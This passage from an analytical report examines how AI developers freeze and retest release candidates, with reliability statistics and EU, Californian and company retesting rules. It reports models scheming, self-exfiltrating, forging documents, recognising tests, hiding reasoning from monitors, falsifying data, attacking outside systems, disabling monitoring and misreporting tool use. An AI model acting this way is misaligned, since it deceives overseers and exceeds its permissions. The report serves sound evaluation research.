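This method would be misleading for refusals. The highest refusal rate among several versions would overstate how often the product refuses, and the lowest might come from a version that no customer will use. A developer has to measure refusals on the version it will release.

Early testing also produces a list of faults to check for in later versions. An expert may need a week of conversation to find a jailbreak in an October checkpoint, but an engineer can try the same jailbreak on the November candidate in minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine for reported jailbreaks, in which the company reproduces each one, adds a protection against it and tests again. A developer could therefore have people do the slow search for faults while training continues, then check the final version for everything they found. These repeat tests wouldn't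 reveal faults that the last round of training introduced, so some searching would still have to wait for the release candidate.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

The best-known warning from an outside tester was about a version that was never released. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue a goal its developers don't want.

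Apollo found that the snapshot practised strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes examples from Apollo's notes. The model had tried to write self-propagating worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), had forged legal documents and had left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to the public or inside the company.

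Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company saw much the same behaviour in its own tests. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt, and most of Apollo's tests used system prompts. Anthropic thought this fault caused most of the problem, though not all of it. It had not yet dealt with the fault when Apollo received the snapshot. According to Quartz, it added mitigations to the final version.

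Anthropic also found that an early checkpoint sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said this probably happened because it had trained the model on published transcripts from its own research into deception.

Later training did not remove every related behavior. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 in general, and not just an early checkpoint, would usually continue once it believed it had begun a workable attempt to copy itself out of the company's servers. Anthropic attributed this to the model deferring too much to its user, who in these tests was supposedly an earlier copy of the model, and linked it to the problem with system prompts.

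Apollo's findings are strong evidence about the snapshot it tested but only indirect evidence about the released model. Anthropic itself explained what had gone wrong and judged the final model fit to release. The most direct check would be for Apollo to run the same tests on the final snapshot, as SecureBio did with the updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the over-obedience caused most of the scheming, the final snapshot should scheme much less often.

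### Whether a freeze would have locked the faults in

If Anthropic had banned all changes to the weights on the day Apollo received its snapshot, it would have had three poor options: release the faulty model, try to contain the fault with prompts and classifiers, or abandon the release. A total freeze at OpenAI on 26 October 2026 would likewise have kept the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra if the repair involved changing the weights. The classifiers would then have been the only working protection against those requests.

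Software projects avoid this outcome by treating a release candidate as a proposal that they can repair and retest if it fails, as Apertis does. OpenAI's work with SecureBio followed this pattern. A rule that let a developer fix serious faults but required it to test the result before release would not have locked in either fault, though it could have delayed the launch.

The Opus 4 snapshot was also too early to count as a release candidate. Anthropic knew about the problem with system prompts and still had training to do, so the snapshot was closer to one of Python's alphas. Apollo's warning was useful partly because it came while Anthropic could still easily act on it. A freeze that began before this kind of testing would preserve an immature model, while one that began the day before launch would give outside testers no stable version to examine.

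This suggests using outside testers twice. Early on, they can look widely for bad behaviour in a model that everybody expects to change. After the freeze, they can repeat the tests that found problems and look for new ones. The second round takes time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend. But SecureBio found the fault in Astra in four days, so a useful check of a release candidate needn't take months.

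### Which version developers now test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two products differ only in their safeguards, and each section names the one that Anthropic tested. Outside testers may get other versions, with or without training to refuse harmful requests, so readers have to check which version was used for each outside result.

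The card also shows why the configuration matters, not just the snapshot. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. When Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the company's chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its answers. Both results are valid, but the first is more relevant to a customer who builds a product on the model without those instructions.

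OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 tests of forbidden content without the safeguards that operate alongside the model, to check the model's own behaviour. It says it continually revises its models, so when it compares a new model with older ones, it retests the older ones in their latest versions. Their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. This gives a fair comparison with what customers use now, but the revisions mean that an older system card may no longer describe its model accurately.

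OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of organisations before the general public. OpenAI said in the preview's card that it planned to publish an updated card at general release, which is sensible when a model may change between the two stages.

SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra came progressively closer to testing the product that customers receive. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints for a week in April, both with the classifiers off. Its three experts spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints, but it ran the exams only on the newer one. SecureBio concluded that it couldn't say how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests in public use, because its figures for the previous model included the classifiers.

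For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio again saw several checkpoints and published results for one described to it as the representative launch candidate. That candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright. SecureBio tested the complete set of safeguards, using BioTIER, only after the limited release in June. The system answered 99% of the harmless requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. The earlier test had missed this gap, even though it used a late checkpoint, because it covered one narrow task. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards before the model was available to the public.

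Even a test of the exact system on sale can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a new programme that repeatedly gives the same 542 biology prompts to released models. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, it covered models from ten developers. Most of their scores hardly changed, but in early November the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This was an improvement for biologists, but someone who had read only the October result would have misjudged the product a month later.

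## How much testing a fixed model can reveal

A freeze keeps the model unchanged during testing, so each test adds to the evidence from earlier ones. But a test period covers only a tiny fraction of the use a popular model gets, and simple statistics show how much that matters.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers run n independent tests on a fixed model and see no failures. If the model really fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

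p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
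| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero, but 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 30,000 a day.

A longer freeze helps here only because it allows more tests. A team that runs 10,000 tests a day can run 140,000 in two weeks, which lowers the limit to about 2,100 failures a day. Testing for another two weeks at the same rate would only halve that limit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if testing is the only evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. A model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure therefore has about an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without one, and at 100 million uses a day, those 10,000 uses take less than nine seconds.

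Safety engineers have long accepted this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way. An AI developer that wants to rule out a very rare catastrophe likewise needs other evidence, such as good reason to think the model lacks the ability to cause one.

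### Why a change weakens old evidence

The n in 3/n is the number of tests run on one version. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 clean tests on a model, fine-tunes it, and then runs 500 clean tests on the new version. The upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which allows up to 600,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. The new version may well be safer than the old one, but the developer has less evidence that it is safe.

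The 10,000 results from the old version would still count if the developer knew how little the change had affected. Let d be the fraction of uses in which the new version fails and the old one did not. The new failure rate is then at most p + d, where p is the old failure rate. The old tests limit p, but the developer needs another way to limit d. If the only way is to test the new version, those tests already limit the new failure rate directly, and the old results don't lower that limit.

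A reviewer can often put a limit on d for a software fix by reading the code and seeing which functions it affects. Adding a classifier that can only block answers makes d zero when the failure in question is a dangerous answer, so all 10,000 tests still count. For fine-tuning, nobody can yet calculate a useful limit on d for a whole model.

For a serious harm, a developer may need to rule out even a few failures in a million. It might reasonably guess that a brief round of fine-tuning left most answers unchanged, but that wouldn't rule out failures this rare.

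### A model of how testers find faults

The 3/n rule covers a test period with no failures. Testers usually find faults, though, and the developer wants to know how many are left. Goel and Okumoto proposed a simple model for estimating that number in 1979, and university course notes such as *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering* still teach it.

Suppose a program starts with a faults, and testers find each remaining fault at the same rate, b per day. The number they find each day is then b times the number left. If m(t) is the expected number found by day t, its rate of increase is b(a − m(t)), and solving that equation gives

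m(t) = a(1 − e<sup>−bt</sup>)

The probability that a fault escapes t days of testing is e<sup>−bt</sup>. Tian (2011), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the corresponding discovery rate, abe<sup>−bt</sup>, which falls as the faults run out. The formulas give averages, and actual counts vary around them.

In an example with invented numbers, a release candidate has 20 faults and b is 0.1 per day. Testers find about two faults on the first day but only about one every two days by the end of a 14-day freeze. They find about 15 in total, so about five reach users.

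Suppose the developer makes a change with four days left, and it adds four faults. Each has a 67% chance of going undetected in the remaining tests, so about 2.7 of them reach users. A further 14 days of testing would cut that to about 0.7.

| When the change goes in | Days of testing left | New faults that escape, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the freeze | 14 | 1.0 |
| Halfway through | 7 | 2.0 |
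| Four days before release | 4 | 2.7 |
| One day before release | 1 | 3.6 |
| Four days before the planned release, with a 14-day delay | 18 | 0.7 |

Making the same change at the start of the freeze would therefore have kept about 1.7 more faults from users. The 14-day delay also means that 1.2 of the original faults reach users instead of 4.9, so most of the delay's benefit is unrelated to the late change.

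The value of b depends on how hard the testers work and how visible the faults are. If the testers doubled their effort for the last four days, about 1.8 of the four late faults would escape instead of 2.7.

### When a late fix is worth taking

The same model gives a rule for late fixes. Let H be the harm that users can expect if the developer leaves a known fault in place. Suppose the fix introduces k new faults on average, each of which does harm h if it reaches users, and T days of testing remain. The fix is worth taking when

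H > k × h × e<sup>−bT</sup>

The left side is the harm the fix removes, and the right side is the expected harm it lets through. If the fix might not work, the developer should multiply H by the chance that it works. In the example, the late change is worth making only if it removes more harm than 2.7 ordinary faults would cause.

Most software fixes easily satisfy this rule. About 8% of Firefox's late changes caused a regression. If we treat that as 0.08 new faults per fix, and keep the example's b and its four days of testing, the right side is about 0.05h. A fix would then be worthwhile even if the old fault did only slightly more than a twentieth as much harm as a typical new one. By this rule, Mozilla's managers were sensible to accept most requests.

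Nobody has a comparable figure for k in fine-tuning, and h could be large because the new fault may be in a more dangerous area than the old one. Fine-tuning a model four days before release to make it lecture users less, for example, would remove a small harm at the risk of weakening its refusals. With its classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost no requests for help evading DNA screening. For a fault like that, H is large enough to justify much more risk.

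The developer can also delay the release to test the fix for longer. Another day of testing is worthwhile if the faults it would catch would do more harm than the delay. With the late change, about 7.6 faults remain on day 14, and one more day would catch about 0.7 of them. By day 28, about 1.9 remain, and another day would catch fewer than 0.2.

### Faults that are hard to find

These calculations depend on the model's assumptions, listed in *E-Notes*, that the faults are independent and equally easy to find, and that developers fix each one immediately without adding another. Goel himself reviewed the weaknesses of such models in *Software Reliability Models* (1985).

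The least realistic assumption is probably that all faults are equally hard to find, and it makes the results too optimistic. Suppose 10 of the 20 faults are easy to find, with b at 0.19, and 10 are hard, with b at 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but testers find 10.6 faults in 14 days instead of 15.

By day 28, the testers are finding a new fault only about once every 12 days, but 7.6 faults are left, nearly all of them hard to find. If all the faults were equally easy to find, only 1.2 would be left. A drop in new findings is therefore weak evidence that a release candidate is clean.

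Faults that testers rarely find may also be rare in use, so each may do less harm. But a fault that occurs once in a million uses still occurs 100 times a day in a product with 100 million daily uses.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. AI safety testers usually violate this assumption on purpose, because random requests would turn up very few dangerous answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns repeatedly that failure rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average use. Passing every test doesn't limit the public failure rate to 3/n either, because attackers may try something the testers left out.

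The tests must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one test than to a thousand.

Even a fair sample can go out of date. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI researchers' measurements of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several GPT-5 releases. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single release than from one release to the next. The researchers acknowledge that changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

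### Models that recognise tests

Testing also reveals less if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also measured how often the original model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored.

| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Records classified as tests | Records with reasoning about grading or monitoring |
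|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The classifying copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. But the researchers also found that reasoning about being tested seemed to affect the model's behavior more often in the alignment tests.

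Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only the other half give information about its behaviour in use, so 10,000 clean tests count as only 5,000. If it recognises 99%, they count as 100, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. A longer freeze would not help much if the testers spent it running more tests of the same kind.

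GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made this problem more pressing. Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a statement in the written reasoning that the model was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the test period was so short. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests even more often than its stated reasoning suggests.

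Recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Yet *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the system card, notes that Sol nearly always reasoned about its grading in this test. Astra never attacked the target.

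A model may even behave worse in a test because it thinks the situation is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside systems, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions.

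### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

If testers cannot run hundreds of millions of tests, they can try to learn more from each one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion would both normally pass a single test, but the first is a much stronger warning.

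Their method estimates this probability for every prompt in a sample, then extrapolates from only the ten highest to a larger number of prompts. Based on the mathematics of extreme values, they expect the negative logarithm of the highest probability to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling to two thirds of its previous value with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then get a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst prompt in 1,000.

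Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against the remaining prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time.

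An estimate with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise but still useful for deciding whether a danger is remote or likely to appear in the first week. The main experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

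The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Attackers who learn from each refusal will break that assumption. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test sample, far fewer than the billions of requests that a popular model may receive. After fine-tuning, a developer would have to estimate the probabilities again, because the new weights may change them.

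### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI uses a different method, deployment simulation, to make tests more like real use. It takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in the new answers. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how accurately the test predicted those rates.

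Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made forecasts for earlier releases after the fact.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

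But for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Much of the correlation may therefore come from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are generally common and which are rare. However, the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these large changes matter more for a release decision.

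Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real systems, and estimate that a perfect copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A simulation therefore needs the same prompt, tools and serving software as the product, which is easier to arrange if the developer has frozen them.

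Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their audit would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they could test the method on, and it was fairly common.

OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex. Because the new model might damage live systems, another model simulated the responses to its commands, using a copy of the original code. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

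Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI's monitor assessed the models' written reasoning, and its other tests found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

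The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, this result only rules out rates of such actions above about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor catches every case and the tasks represent future use. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

Outside testers can use the same method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

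Simulation makes it easier to repeat broad tests after a late repair, because the developer already has the conversations and graders. But it cannot find failures that are too rare for the sample. For example, Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. Old conversations also don't show what people will try once a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

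## Which changes should reopen testing

A developer that freezes its release candidate needs a rule for which tests to repeat after accepting a change. In Python, the release manager uses their own judgement. An AI developer needs a written rule more than the Python project does, because its product has more parts and nobody can tell what a change to the weights does by reading it.

### Possible rules

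The strictest rule is to repeat every test after any change. This requires no judgement about which changes matter, but it is unworkable for a whole AI system. SecureBio took seven days to report on the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company that changed something every week would never finish testing. The rule would also delay a classifier that blocks a newly discovered jailbreak. Repeating every test makes sense only where the tests are quick, as with Anthropic's promise to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

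A developer can instead list the kinds of change that require new tests, such as new weights or a new prompt. Anyone with access to the records can check whether the developer followed the list. But the kind of change is a poor predictor of its effect, and lists leave some kinds out. A list of "weights and prompts" might not have covered xAI's July 2025 update to Grok, which changed neither the model nor the prompt file.

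Another rule is to retest when the system's behaviour shifts by more than a set amount. This bases the decision on what users will experience, but it works only for behaviour that somebody measures.

Finally, a developer can test in proportion to predicted risk, as Meta does when it scores code changes. But AI developers lack Meta's records of which changes caused which harms, and their predictions can be badly wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since, in effect, replaced this kind of prediction with a fixed category by requiring monitoring during reinforcement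 learning for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. This monitoring takes about 20% more computing.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall object that current rules rely on phrases such as "material change" without tying them to anything measurable. They propose three triggers with different consequences.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
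|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a limit, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation required by EU law, and possibly reconsider the model's legal classification |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a limit | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | The developer changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed time |

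One way to measure drift is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings before and after a change. Another is to check how often the model still produces output in a required format. Either test can show that answers have changed but not whether they are worse, so drift leads only to new documentation.

The proposal has some gaps as a rule for release. It requires developers to disclose a component change but not to test it. If xAI had disclosed its July update within a week, the disclosure could have come long after the harm. New weights are not on the list of components, so the proposal requires nothing after a round of fine-tuning unless a test detects a shift. And a developer can't know whether it has set off the capability trigger until it has run the benchmarks and safety prompts. In practice, it would need to run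 a short set of tests after every change that might matter, and run the expensive tests only when a change fails the short set.

Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers may tune their models to the test set while behaviour on other prompts drifts. This can happen without any dishonesty. A team that adjusts a candidate until it refuses all 500 prompts in a fixed set has learned little about whether it would refuse others. Changing the prompts regularly would help, as would letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, though Abraham and Bucknall don't expect either to solve the problem. Each time the prompts change, the developer must also run the old version on the new prompts before it can compare the two versions.

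### How small a shift a test can detect

Abraham and Bucknall leave the numerical limits open. Any limit has to allow for chance variation in the model's answers.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 dangerous requests and the tested version answers 20 of them, or 2%. A second run of the same version might answer 15 or 26. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is

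√(2 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

If the developer sets the limit at two standard deviations, it will investigate when a new version answers at least 13 more requests than the old one. If a change raises the true rate of dangerous answers by half, from 2% to 3%, the expected increase is only 10, and the test will detect the change a little over a third of the time. With 10,000 requests, the limit is 40 extra answers and the expected increase is 100, so the test will almost always detect the change.

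This limit also produces a false alarm about 2% of the time. A developer that applies it separately to 20 kinds of harm will get at least one false alarm from more than a third of harmless changes. After an alarm, the developer can rerun the test on new samples before doing anything that takes more work.

Small shifts can also add up. Ten changes that each raise the rate by 0.3 percentage points would take it from 2% to 5%, and a test of 1,000 requests would probably miss each one. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested one, not only with the version just before it.

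### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety chapter.

The code has two levels of testing. Developers run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify. These points might depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or who has access. Developers must also do a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again under certain conditions. They need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate".

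Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a developer must update its model report, the account of a model's risks that it gives the EU's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples include further post-training that materially changes the model, access to new tools, and serious incidents. If the developer's own change makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

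This is the closest current law comes to a rule for freeze exceptions, but it depends heavily on the word "materially". The code doesn't specify how far a refusal rate must fall, or how a developer should decide that an old result still applies. The phrase "reasonable grounds" also gives developers an incentive to test less, because a developer that runs fewer tests will have fewer grounds for suspicion. The lighter tests are meant to prevent this, but the developer decides when to run them.

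The code also reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, most of the assessment work will go into Opus. Models that are similarly safe or safer can also skip assessment by independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The other exemption is for developers that cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

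Appendix 2.2 of the code sets the conditions for treating a new model as similar to an older one. The developer must find no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher than the older model's. There must also be no known difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

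A developer might want to use this exemption for a release candidate it has just fine-tuned. Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge would be a poor basis for this, because they can miss weak refusals like those in GPT-6.2 Astra. The condition about known differences would exclude a model with weaker refusals only if somebody had tested its refusals.

Developers have had little time to learn how strictly regulators will read these terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026.

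### Modified models in EU and Californian law

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also set a numerical threshold for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold was meant to determine who has legal duties, not when a model needs new safety tests.

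The computing threshold would be a poor guide to which changes should reopen testing anyway. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and another company fine-tunes it on 10 million, the fine-tuning takes about a millionth of the original computing power, because each token takes roughly the same amount. Betley's team produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with a dataset no larger than 10 million tokens. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold also has little to do with prompts, classifiers or routing. When the original developer does more training, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model.

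California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

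SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. This lets them adapt the rule to new kinds of change, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The law also requires a report but no particular test. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

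### What developers' own frameworks require

Two OpenAI documents are relevant to retesting. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* largely follows the EU code. The company will update a model report if something, such as further post-training, materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. Every six months it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Because the first exception depends only on capabilities, it could cover a model that refuses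 less than before, although the general rule about undermined safety cases would still apply.

The same framework says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model. That wording doesn't commit the company to testing every update. OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with SB 53, but the framework doesn't define a substantially modified model.

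OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is mainly concerned with whether a model has become capable enough to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
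- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if they make the earlier reports on its abilities or safeguards inapplicable
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability

A developer can only discover an unexpected increase by testing for it, so the last item can apply only after some testing has happened. According to a footnote, a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This makes sense if the concern is that a model has learned to design weapons, since a short round of fine-tuning rarely teaches that, but it does not address emergent misalignment, which can arise without any gain in capability.

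These rules are likely to change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the highest threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would need a safety argument before starting a late round of such training, much as OpenStack's teams need permission for a late feature.

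Other companies have tried numerical triggers. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. In the first version of its framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to reassess models after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. These limits are easier to check than a "material" change, but neither policy would require a new assessment after one late round of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies several times.

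Those revisions are hard to follow. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% when mentioning the general type of commitment was enough. About three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to point these out than changes that strengthened one. Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, a customer may not realize that a retesting rule has changed since they last read it. SB 53 requires a company to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the modification within 30 days, but not a list of what changed.

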